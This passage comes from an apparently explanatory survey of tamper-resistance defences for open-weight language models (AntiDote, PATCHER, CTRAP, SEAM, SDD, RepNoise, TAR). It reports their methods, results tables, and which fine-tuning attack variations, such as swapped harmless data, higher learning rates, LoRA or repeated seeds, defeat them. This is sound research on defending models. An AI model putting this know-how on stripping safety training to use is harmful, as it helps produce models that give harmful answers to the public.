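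$$L_{\text{safe}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{CE}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The last two terms are AntiDote's retain loss. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the prediction loss on ordinary instructions and mathematics problems, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes from the original model's token probabilities. The defender computes both with the patch removed, so that the attack doesn't distort what the model learns about ordinary tasks. For a 12-billion-parameter model, training took about as long as with Booster and used 73.6 GB of memory, compared with 82.5 GB for Booster.

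### How AntiDote performed

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten open-weight models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on data that was 20% harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful afterwards for four of the models, and the average over all ten.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.6B | 31.5 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
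| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Average of ten models | 38.6 | 29.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |

AntiDote had the lowest rate on nine of the ten models, but its average lead over Booster, which simulates a single attack step, is only 2.2 points. According to the abstract, AntiDote is up to 27.4% more robust than earlier methods. This figure matches the relative drop from Booster's 13.5% to AntiDote's 9.8% on Gemma-3-27B, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. If the figure comes from this comparison, it describes the fine-tuning test, not the larger set of attacks for which the paper is better known.

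That set contains 52 attacks, which Sanyal and colleagues describe as a mix of jailbreak prompts, manipulation of internal activations and direct changes to the weights. In the conference paper, they don't report how many are of each kind. The four they name are all prompts: role-playing, adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a prompt), hypothetical framing and distracting instructions. AntiDote kept harmful answers low against most of the 52, but without the breakdown this result is weak evidence about harmful fine-tuning.

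Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote against hypothetical framing and distracting instructions. This may be because the hypernetwork rarely produced patches with a similar effect, so the defender never learned to resist them. Sanyal and colleagues say instead that such prompts fool the hypernetwork by making the activations look normal. That can't be literally true, because the hypernetwork is used only in training, not when someone prompts the released model.

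AntiDote claims to reduce usefulness by less than 0.5% on tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and GSM8K. After fine-tuning on each test's own data mixed with 20% harmful examples, the AntiDote model was 0.4 to 0.6 points more accurate on these three than the model with supervised fine-tuning only, and 0.6 points less accurate on a fourth test, of logical reasoning. These figures measure how well the model learns a new task, which matters to people who adapt it, but not how much usefulness the released model had lost before any fine-tuning. AntiDote was safer than Booster after fine-tuning with MMLU data (3.1% harmful answers against 7.1%), but less safe with GSM8K data (8.8% against 6.5%).

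### PATCHER: one attack for a thousand updates

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, keeps real fine-tuning as its simulated attack. Each round has three steps:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, $\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta$, is the attack vector.
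3. Keep $\delta$ fixed and update $\theta$ for 1,000 steps to reduce the defender's loss.

The defender's loss is

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{CE}}(\theta + \delta;\, D_{\text{safe}}) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{safe}})$$

where $D_{\text{safe}}$ contains safe answers to harmful prompts and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term trains the model to give these answers with the attack vector added, and the second trains it to give them without. The loss has no separate term for ordinary tasks.

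Suppose a model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and the simulated attack moves them to (1.3, 1.6). The attack vector is (0.3, −0.4). If the defender's updates then bring the weights to (0.9, 2.1), PATCHER adds the same vector and measures the first term at (1.2, 1.7), even though a new attack from (0.9, 2.1) might have ended somewhere else.

PATCHER and TAR both treat each attack as a fixed displacement, but TAR recomputes it after every update, while PATCHER does so only after every 1,000 updates. Over 15 rounds, PATCHER makes 15,000 updates and runs 4,500 attack steps, or 300 per round. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million steps.

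With PATCHER, resistance to one simulated attack carried over to the next, at least when both drew on the same dataset. Over the 15 rounds, each new attack tended to increase the loss on safe answers more slowly than earlier ones had, even before the defender had trained against its vector. The loss on harmful answers also stayed higher during the simulated attacks than it did with ordinary safety training, although PATCHER never trains for this directly.

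Raising $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the two terms, made the model more resistant, but above 0.5 the model began to do much better on safe answers with the attack vector attached than without it. At $\alpha = 1$, the released model sometimes wrote incoherent text. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* handles an ageing attack vector differently, refreshing the stored displacement once per pass through the training data and running a new short attack from the displaced weights, so part of every simulated attack is up to date.

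### Two limits on the gradient error

PATCHER's developers prove two propositions about the error in the defender's gradient, relative to the exact meta-gradient for the attack that will really happen. The first concerns a simulated attack of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, at least as long. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error is at most about

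$$\eta\,\big[\,M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\,\big]$$

Here $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and $G$ bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The first part of the bound comes from the first-order approximation and grows with the length of the real attack, whatever the defender does. The second part comes from stopping the simulation too early and shrinks to zero as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one.

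The second proposition shows that when the simulated and real attacks both last $T$ steps, using the same attack vector for $k$ updates adds about $\eta^2 M_- M_+ T k$ to the bound. The learning rate is squared because two small effects multiply. Each update moves the starting weights only slightly, and this changes the attack vector by only a fraction of the distance moved. With PATCHER's learning rate of 0.00001 and $k = 1{,}000$, the extra term is $0.01\,M_+$ times the error from the first-order approximation, or about a tenth of that error if $M_+$ were 10.

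Both proofs assume that the attacker uses plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate as the defender's simulated attack. The experiments use AdamW, and a real attacker would choose their own data. The bounds therefore explain why the method is reasonable, but can't be used to predict how well it works.

The ablations support the propositions only loosely. PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack lasted 50 steps and improved quickly as the length rose to 300, but further increases helped less and less. The real attack lasted 2,000 steps, so going from 50 to 300 closed only 13% of the gap between the simulated and real lengths. The first proposition can't explain why that change helped so much, or why further increases helped so little. PATCHER's developers suggest that a difference between the simulated and real data sends the two attacks in different directions,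 and that this matters more as the simulated attack gets longer.

Reusing each vector for more updates made the defence noticeably weaker. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 8.8% with 200 updates per vector, 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000. The main experiments use 1,000, which requires the least compute of the three settings.

### Protection depends on the attacker's data

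The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. After defending it, the researchers attacked it by fine-tuning all its parameters for eight epochs on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and 800 from GSM8K.

PATCHER's training used harmful answers from BeaverTails, a large public dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The harmful answers in the real attacks came from another part of BeaverTails or from one of two other datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in per cent, first with ordinary safety training and then with PATCHER.

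| Harmful data in the attack | AdvBench prompts | BeaverTails prompts | HEx-PHI prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 → 18.2 | 38.8 → 18.1 | 58.6 → 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 → 37.1 | 29.8 → 18.8 | 66.6 → 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 → 71.4 | 25.2 → 15.7 | 71.1 → 57.3 |

On AdvBench, PATCHER removed two thirds of the harmful answers when the attacker's data resembled PATCHER's own, nearly half when the attacker used PKU-SafeRLHF, and 6% when the attacker used Toxic-DPO. The reduction with Toxic-DPO was 4.7 points, less than the 6.2-point standard deviation between runs of the model with ordinary safety training. PKU-SafeRLHF has the same lead author as BeaverTails, which may be one reason its results fall between the other two.

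This is the most important result for judging PATCHER, because a defender has to guess which data an attacker will choose. The three attacks used the same training procedure and differed only in their harmful examples. The attack vector evidently depends on the specific data that produced it, so a model that resists one vector may have little resistance to another.

Even after the Toxic-DPO attack, PATCHER gave 38% fewer harmful answers on BeaverTails prompts, which resemble the ones it had learned to refuse. Part of this reduction may therefore come from stronger training on familiar requests rather than from general resistance to fine-tuning.

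The size of the benefit also depends on who judges the answers. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max, a large language model. For the attack with BeaverTails data, PATCHER's developers repeated the scoring with four other models. The AdvBench rate for ordinary safety training dropped from 56.0% to between 19.5% and 31.1%, while PATCHER's rate stayed between 14.0% and 21.9%. PATCHER still did better under every judge, but it reduced the AdvBench rate by less than a third instead of two thirds. A student labelled 200 AdvBench answers by hand and agreed with Qwen3-Max on 42 of the 54 it had marked as harmful.

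TAR did worse than ordinary safety training here, with 91.2% on AdvBench after the BeaverTails attack. Unlike TAR's refusal version, PATCHER also made the model more resistant to prompt attacks. An automated search for adversarial suffixes succeeded on 15.0% of AdvBench requests with PATCHER and 53.5% with ordinary safety training. When a second language model kept rewriting the requests, the rates were 53.5% with PATCHER and 95.5% with ordinary safety training.

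### Other changes to the attack

PATCHER weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Its developers suggest that training on more examples gives noisier gradients, so the attack can move in directions that the simulated attacks never took. Training for more steps on a fixed dataset had much less effect on PATCHER's lead over the other methods. This suggests that an attacker gains more from collecting new examples than from training longer on the same ones.

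The researchers also varied the attack in ways that someone who knew about PATCHER might try. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three sets of test prompts.

| Change to the BeaverTails attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) in place of GSM8K | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Coding instructions in place of GSM8K | 48.7 | 36.2 |
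| Harmless examples first, then harmful ones | 44.5 | 30.8 |
| Another optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Learning rate twice as high | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| DPO, then ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Short training against refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.1 |
| LoRA at the higher learning rate, rank 32 | 67.5 | 61.0 |

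Changing only the harmless part of the data doubled PATCHER's rate, from 20.9% to 42.8%, even though the attacker used exactly the kind of harmful examples that PATCHER had trained against. The developers suggest that general instructions resemble harmful requests more than mathematics problems do, and so interfere more with what the model learned about refusing.

PATCHER usually resisted attacks better than ordinary safety training, but the attacker's best result matters most. In this table, the best result was 64.4% against PATCHER and 79.9% against ordinary safety training, a reduction of about a fifth. One reason for the weakness is that PATCHER's simulated attacker never directly lowers the probability of refusals. The DPO attack does, and it made PATCHER's refusals much less probable after about 500 steps. The developers propose simulating attackers with a wider range of learning rates,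 optimisers and losses. TAR already varies the learning rate, but some attacks still succeed against it.

On GSM8K, a harmless fine-tuning task, the PATCHER model solved 29.6% of problems after the default attack with full-parameter fine-tuning, but only 16.6% with LoRA at rank 32. PATCHER is unlikely to be the main cause of the low LoRA score, because the model with ordinary safety training solved only 16.0% under the same LoRA attack. The developers suspect that making a model less sensitive to weight changes leaves low-rank updates too weak to teach it much, which may be true at other settings.

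PATCHER also helped larger models, though by less. With BeaverTails as the attack data, it reduced the AdvBench rate from 56.2% to 33.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% on Llama3-8B. These are relative reductions of 41% and 38%, compared with 68% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Developers would mostly want to protect models far larger than any of these.

### Time and memory

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the costs of training each defence were as follows.

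| Method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35.0 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 35.5 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 70.6 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44.1 |
| PATCHER, parallel version | 1.55 | 91.0 |

PATCHER's simulated attacks were 300 times as long as Booster's, but it ran so few of them that it was still faster. The comparison with TAR is even more favourable to PATCHER than it looks from the running times, because TAR made only 250 updates in its 2.5 hours. PATCHER uses the extra memory mainly to store the attack vector, which has one number for every weight in the model.

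The parallel version runs the attacker and the defender on separate processors, so neither waits for the other. The defender's weights have changed by the time an attack finishes, so the new attack vector runs from the current weights to an attacked copy of older ones and includes a step back towards a less defended model. This did little harm in most tests. After the BeaverTails attack, the AdvBench rate was 19.0% instead of 18.2%, although the rate on BeaverTails prompts rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

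### Tests by other teams

Outside researchers do not appear to have tested either method. Zloczower and colleagues classify AntiDote, but their experiments cover six other defences. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences for TamperBench, but not AntiDote or PATCHER. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a newer defence and compares it with Booster, Antibody and RepNoise (a method that pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise). PATCHER's developers describe AntiDote as designed mainly for methods that need little compute, such as LoRA, but did not test it.

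Readers also cannot compare the two methods through a shared baseline. Both teams tested Booster on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, against fine-tuning data that was 20% harmful. In the AntiDote experiments, Booster reduced harmful answers from 38.1% to 8.8%. In the PATCHER experiments, harmful answers averaged 76.8% both with Booster and with ordinary safety training. The versions of Llama, test prompts and judges differed, but the size of the gap suggests that AntiDote was tested against a much milder attack than PATCHER was, and that its 5.9% on Llama would have been considerably higher under the stronger attack.

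## Making harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness

Most of the defences so far try to keep the attacked model from complying with harmful requests. Self-destruction defences, whose name comes from the MLAC paper, let it comply but make the attack ruin its general ability.

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach because unlearning failed in their experiments. They applied two unlearning methods to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. Both methods slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the loss on harmful answers was about as low as in an undefended model. They blame the model's general ability to learn from new data, which unlearning leaves intact, and conclude that a defence should remove that ability when someone trains the model to do harm.

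### CTRAP: one simulated step, then collapse

CTRAP (short for "collapse trap") uses the two-level objective with a different loss at the attacked weights. The collapse loss is low when the model predicts one fixed token $e$ at every position, whatever the text before it:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(e \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta)$$

The defender computes this loss on ordinary dialogue, after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning:

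$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

The alignment data includes the same 5,000 ordinary dialogues, so the defender trains the model to continue them normally at the released weights but to repeat "error" after one step of harmful fine-tuning. Each update requires three gradients, and training takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training.

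Yi and colleagues assume that the attacker uses a fine-tuning service, and their attack trains the model with LoRA for 20 passes over the data. Without a defence, Gemma-2-9B answered 7.1% of harmful test prompts harmfully after fine-tuning on 100 examples, all of them harmful, and 65.5% after 500. With CTRAP the rates were 2.7% and 11.3%, while Booster's rate after 500 examples was 66.9%. When harmful examples made up a quarter of a film-review dataset, CTRAP lowered the rate from 28.4% to 3.3%. It did less well on Llama-2-7B, where the rate averaged 10.4% across purely harmful datasets of five sizes, compared with 34.2% without a defence.

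These rates don't show that the model collapsed, because refusals and nonsense both score as harmless. The main experiments give little direct evidence of collapse, only a sample answer that repeats "error" and a plot of the collapse loss. Yi and colleagues describe this loss as rising during a harmful attack, but by their own definition, a rise would mean that the model was becoming less likely to output the token. The harmful-answer rate also grew from 2.5% with 300 examples to 11.3% with 500, whereas a collapse that deepened with every harmful step should have kept it near zero.

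The simulated step size, $\alpha$, has to be set correctly. With 100 harmful examples, the rate was 2.2% at the default $\alpha$ of 0.1, but between 8.4% and 12.2% at the four other values tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 1.

### SEAM: opposed gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, run no simulated attack. Their method, SEAM, compares two gradients at the current weights: $g_a$, from the loss on harmful answers, and $g_b$, from the loss on ordinary instructions. It trains the model to minimise their cosine similarity:

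$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The value is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ changes the benign loss by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$, so opposed gradients make it rise. Suppose a model has two weights, the benign gradient is (3, 4) and the step size is 0.01:

| Harmful gradient | Cosine similarity | Change in harmful loss | Change in benign loss |
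|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | −0.25 | +0.24 |

The attacker makes the same progress in every row. In the first row the step also improves the model at ordinary tasks, and in the last row the model gets worse at those tasks almost as fast as it learns to do harm.

SEAM is therefore closer to simulating an attack than it first appears, because lowering the dot product has the same effect as raising the benign loss after one very small harmful step. But the cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients. If the benign gradient were (0.3, 0.4), the cosine in the last row would still be −0.96, but the benign loss would rise by only 0.024. A well-trained model may well have a small benign gradient, so a few harmful steps might do little damage to its usefulness.

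Wang and colleagues counter short attacks by adding a loss that makes harmful answers less likely in the released model. The attacker then needs more steps, and each step damages the model. A third loss trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts. In their tests, this preserved general ability better than training on ordinary instructions did.

### Avoiding second derivatives

To minimise the cosine, the defender needs the Hessians of the two losses, $H_a$ and $H_b$. Let $\bar g_a$ and $\bar g_b$ be the two gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ their cosine similarity. Then

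$$\nabla L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_a \delta_a}{\|g_a\|} + \frac{H_b \delta_b}{\|g_b\|}, \qquad \delta_a = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_a, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_a - c\,\bar g_b$$

As in MAML, the defender needs only each Hessian's product with a vector, which SEAM estimates by moving the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the vector and measuring how much the gradient changes:

$$H_a \delta_a \approx \frac{g_a(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_a) - g_a(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

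For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^3$, the gradient is $3w^2$ and the second derivative at $w = 1$ is 6. Dividing the difference between the gradients at $w = 1 + \epsilon$ and $w = 1$ by $\epsilon$ gives an estimate of 6.003 when $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 6.3 when $\epsilon = 0.1$. Wang and colleagues prove that the error grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, but a very small $\epsilon$ causes rounding errors. They used 0.001 and found that 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more worked badly.

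Each update needs four gradients for this term, two at the current weights and two at shifted weights. These gradients let SEAM keep the second-order information that TAR's first-order approximation discards.

### SEAM's results

In the main test, the attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates and with 20 random seeds. The harmfulness score is the average output of a classifier, in per cent. Ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Before the attack, ability was 51.6% without SEAM and 50.8% with it.

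| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Fine-tuning at the two highest learning rates destroyed the model. Its sample answers at 0.0001 were strings of commas and words such as "the" and "to". At 0.00005 the sample answers were ordinary, coherent refusals, so SEAM protects against weaker attacks mostly by making the model resist them and only partly by making it lose ability.

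The gradient term causes the collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut its weight to a hundredth of the default, the attack at 0.0001 produced a harmfulness score of 67.5% and left ability at 47.3%. The effect doesn't depend on a close match between the benign data and the tests, since using mathematics questions instead of general instructions gave similar results.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. They state that no attack in their main comparison met both conditions, but three results elsewhere in the paper do. A model trained on half of the harm categories and attacked with the other half reached 11.7% harmfulness with 49.7% ability at the lowest learning rate. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 17.5% harmfulness with 40.4% ability, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 12.6% with 35.5%. These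 failures are mild. Both Llama 3 models lost more than a fifth of their ability, while Hossain and colleagues allow a loss of only 10% in a successful attack.

### SDD: fluent answers to the wrong question

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful prompt, drawn from 14 categories, with a randomly chosen good answer to a different question. A request for help with bullying, for example, might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A similarity check replaces any answer that happens to be relevant. The defender then runs 500 steps of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about 8,000 such pairs, with no simulated attack or comparison of gradients.

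The idea is that harmful fine-tuning makes the model's original answers less likely. The attacker loses nothing of value if those answers are refusals, but if they are fluent, informative text, Chen and colleagues expect the attack to damage the model's general ability to produce such text.

This argument has a gap because the attacker's harmful answers are usually fluent too, so training on them could preserve fluency while changing only which answer goes with which prompt. The accompanying theorem shows that general ability can fall under some conditions, but doesn't show that SDD creates them. The last step of its proof also requires an inequality that no set of non-negative feature counts can satisfy, although the theorem may still be true.

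SDD's experimental results are better than its theory. Chen and colleagues repeated the 2023 attacks by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating stayed at 0% with SDD, compared with 50–80% without it. On the base model, which had no safety training, the share was 15–21% with SDD and 43–57% without it.

In a separate test of the chat model, harmful fine-tuning lowered the SDD model's MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, close to guessing. Its score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 33.0% to 13.8%. Chen and colleagues don't report what the same attack did to the undefended model, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage SDD caused. In the SEAM experiments, undefended models lost almost no ability, which suggests that SDD caused most of the damage here.

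Answering a harmful request with an unrelated biography is odd behaviour for a released model, so Chen and colleagues also trained a version that first says it refuses and then gives the irrelevant answer. This version resisted attacks about as well as the one that gives only the irrelevant answer.

### Whether the coupling lasts

All three methods link harmful training to model damage only at the released weights or very close to them. Zloczower and colleagues object that nothing enforces this link once the attacker starts changing the weights. In all their CTRAP and SDD runs, harmfulness rose over three epochs of attack. For SEAM, the total change in the benign loss is the sum of the changes from each step. Early steps may raise that loss, but later steps can lower it again if the harmful and benign gradients stop being opposed.

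Wang and colleagues support their explanation with plots of the two gradients pointing in opposite directions. The plots describe the model before any attack and show only two dimensions. They chose these two after excluding the dimension in which the gradients differ most in every model. The plots are therefore little help in judging what happens after a thousand steps of fine-tuning.

Longer attacks at low learning rates are a better test. Each cell gives harmfulness and then ability, in per cent.

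| Attack steps | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 6.3, 45.5 | 9.7, 40.5 |
| 12,500 | 9.9, 39.2 | 0.0, 25.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.0, 25.7 | 0.0, 25.0 |

Slow training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, which is good evidence that the coupling extends well beyond the released weights. But before the collapse, harmfulness came within a fraction of a point of the 10% threshold while the model still had most of its ability. Harmfulness may have gone higher between the six end points, and an attacker who saves copies during training can keep the best one.

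Wang and colleagues also tested SEAM against an attacker who knows about the defence and adds a term to realign the two gradients. Harmfulness stayed at or below 8.2%, and the model's ability still collapsed at the higher learning rates. They suggest that the loss surface is too irregular for the attacker to retrace the defender's optimisation path.

A collapsed model is also hard to repair. Training one for fifty passes over 10,000 ordinary examples raised its ability only from 24.5% to 25.5%. But an attacker doesn't have to repair it, and can instead go back to the original download and try other settings.

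### Attackers who also train on ordinary data

If harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability, an attacker can try to repair the damage by training on ordinary examples at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this attack, both at a learning rate of 0.00005.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary instructions. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 76.6%, while the SEAM model's reached 9.5%. The SEAM model's ability score was 50.8%, almost unchanged by the attack. The results show almost no loss of usefulness as the harmful share grows, although Wang and colleagues describe a gradual one. The ordinary data had prevented the self-destruction, and the remaining protection came from the model's resistance to learning harmful behaviour.

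In the other experiment, the attacker kept the harmful data and added a penalty for getting worse at ordinary instructions. As the weight of this penalty rose from 0 to 0.2, SEAM's harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and its ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that SEAM withstands such attacks, and it did in the settings they tried. But at the largest weight tested, both scores were still moving in the attacker's favour, and harmfulness was just below the 10% threshold. Three successive harmfulness scores (5.5, 5.5 and 9.1) are also identical in the two experiments, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

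CTRAP's low harmfulness on mixed data could likewise come from either refusal or collapse. Chen and colleagues tested SDD with harmful data and with ordinary data, but not with a mixture of the two.

### Honest users

In the usual tests, harmless fine-tuning did not break the defended models, although this is a risk of the approach. After fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks, SEAM models scored within about three points of undefended ones, and higher on two of the tasks. CTRAP matched ordinary safety training on average, although it was three points worse at school mathematics on Qwen2-7B. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations slightly raised the SDD models' MMLU scores.

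These datasets are an easy test because they look nothing like harmful ones. Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, fine-tuning SEAM on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its ability score rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%, and its wrongful refusals on a separate test fell from 16% to 8%. None of the three papers tests fine-tuning by users whose legitimate work requires harmful text, such as a team training a content filter. Their gradients would presumably be more like an attacker's than those of other legitimate users.

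SEAM can make a model less useful even to people who never fine-tune it. It lowered Llama-2's ability score by less than one point, but lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 61.5% to 55.2%. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found a similar drop when they trained their own SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 63.0% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original, and refused 2.6% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1%.

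Kuo and colleagues' version of SEAM also gave little protection. After harmful fine-tuning, it answered 73.4% of harmful test prompts harmfully, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. A model that produced only commas and stray words could not have scored that high, so the model evidently didn't collapse, though it may have lost some ability. Kuo and colleagues used different training data and 2,000 training steps instead of 500, whereas Wang and colleagues had searched for the best learning rate for each model. Either the original results depend on careful tuning or the new training setup was poor. A developer who wanted to use SEAM would have to fine-tune the finished model on harmful data to find out whether the defence works.

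## What small changes to the attack do to a defence

SEAM worked for its developers but hardly at all for Kuo and colleagues, who had trained their own version. In their 2025 evaluation paper, Qi and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of retraining by attacking finished models that two teams had released. These were TAR's biology model, in its original and corrected versions, and a model defended with RepNoise, which simulates no attacker. Nearly all the attacks stayed within the limits each team had set, yet small changes to the attack or the test overturned many of the published results. This criticism came from within the field, as the evaluation's last author, Peter Henderson, had led the work on MLAC.

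### Average-case and worst-case claims

A claim that a safeguard is durable can mean two things. An average-case claim is about ordinary users, who might remove a safeguard by accident while adapting the model to their own work. A worst-case claim is about an adversary who wants the safeguard gone and will use whatever works. Let $s(a, r)$ be the model's score for harmfulness or hazardous knowledge after attack $a$ with random seed $r$, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Then, for a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

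$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_r\big[s(a, r)\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A},\; r}\, s(a, r)$$

For TAR's biology model, the published average was 35.2%, while the best attack reached 68%. The average depends on which attacks the evaluators include. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the 2024 version were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same text with different settings, and that only two used LoRA, which broke the defence. Giving LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning equal weight would raise the final version's average from 35.2% to about 49%.

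A worst-case claim can still have limits. One standard rating for safes certifies that an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools needs at least 15 minutes to break in. The developers of a defence can likewise state which tools and how much computation they assume an attacker has, but they must then search hard for attacks within those limits. Both teams had restricted their claims to fine-tuning, and the evaluation did not use other methods, such as deleting selected weights.

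### RepNoise, a defence with no simulated attacker

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and merely routes around it. RepNoise tries to remove that knowledge by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term keeps the model good at predicting harmless text, and the last makes it worse at predicting harmful answers. The middle term measures how far each layer's activations for harmful text are from random noise. If they were pure noise, they would contain no information about the text, and later layers could not use them to produce a harmful answer.

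The developers attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates, and scored its answers with a classifier from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model scored 0.47 to 0.74 after these six attacks, and the RepNoise model scored 0.08 to 0.13. When RepNoise was trained without its noise term, the score reached at least 0.64 in every attack but the mildest. RepNoise lowered MMLU accuracy only from 46% to 45%.

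Rosati and colleagues attribute the result to how deeply RepNoise changes the model. When they froze the first ten layers while training the defence, the protection disappeared. A simple classifier using the model's activations was also worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones after RepNoise than before. They acknowledge that higher learning rates, more data or a slightly different set of harmful questions can defeat the method.

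### Running the same attack again

The published RepNoise attacks always used the fine-tuning examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the developers' model, code, data and settings but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as the undefended model. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate, but they came from a run that had gone well for the defender.

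TAR showed the same pattern. The corrected biology model scored 28.1% on the WMDP biology questions before any attack, compared with 71.1% for the undefended model. The evaluators reran three of the original 1,000-step attacks with five seeds each. In the published results, two had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. In the new results, the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60%.

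An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best run. If an attack works one time in five, five attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success and ten have an 89% chance. Each of these TAR attacks took between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. A data-centre processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second could run any one of them in under 40 minutes, so repeating an attack takes little computing time.

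In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirm the variation and trace it to a software fault. A library had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so the test attacks used data orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks. The original tests had therefore shown resistance to familiar sequences of updates, but gave little evidence of resistance to new ones. With the fault corrected, five repeats of a 1,000-step attack all stalled for the first 500 steps and then diverged, so the early protection doesn't depend on one particular order.

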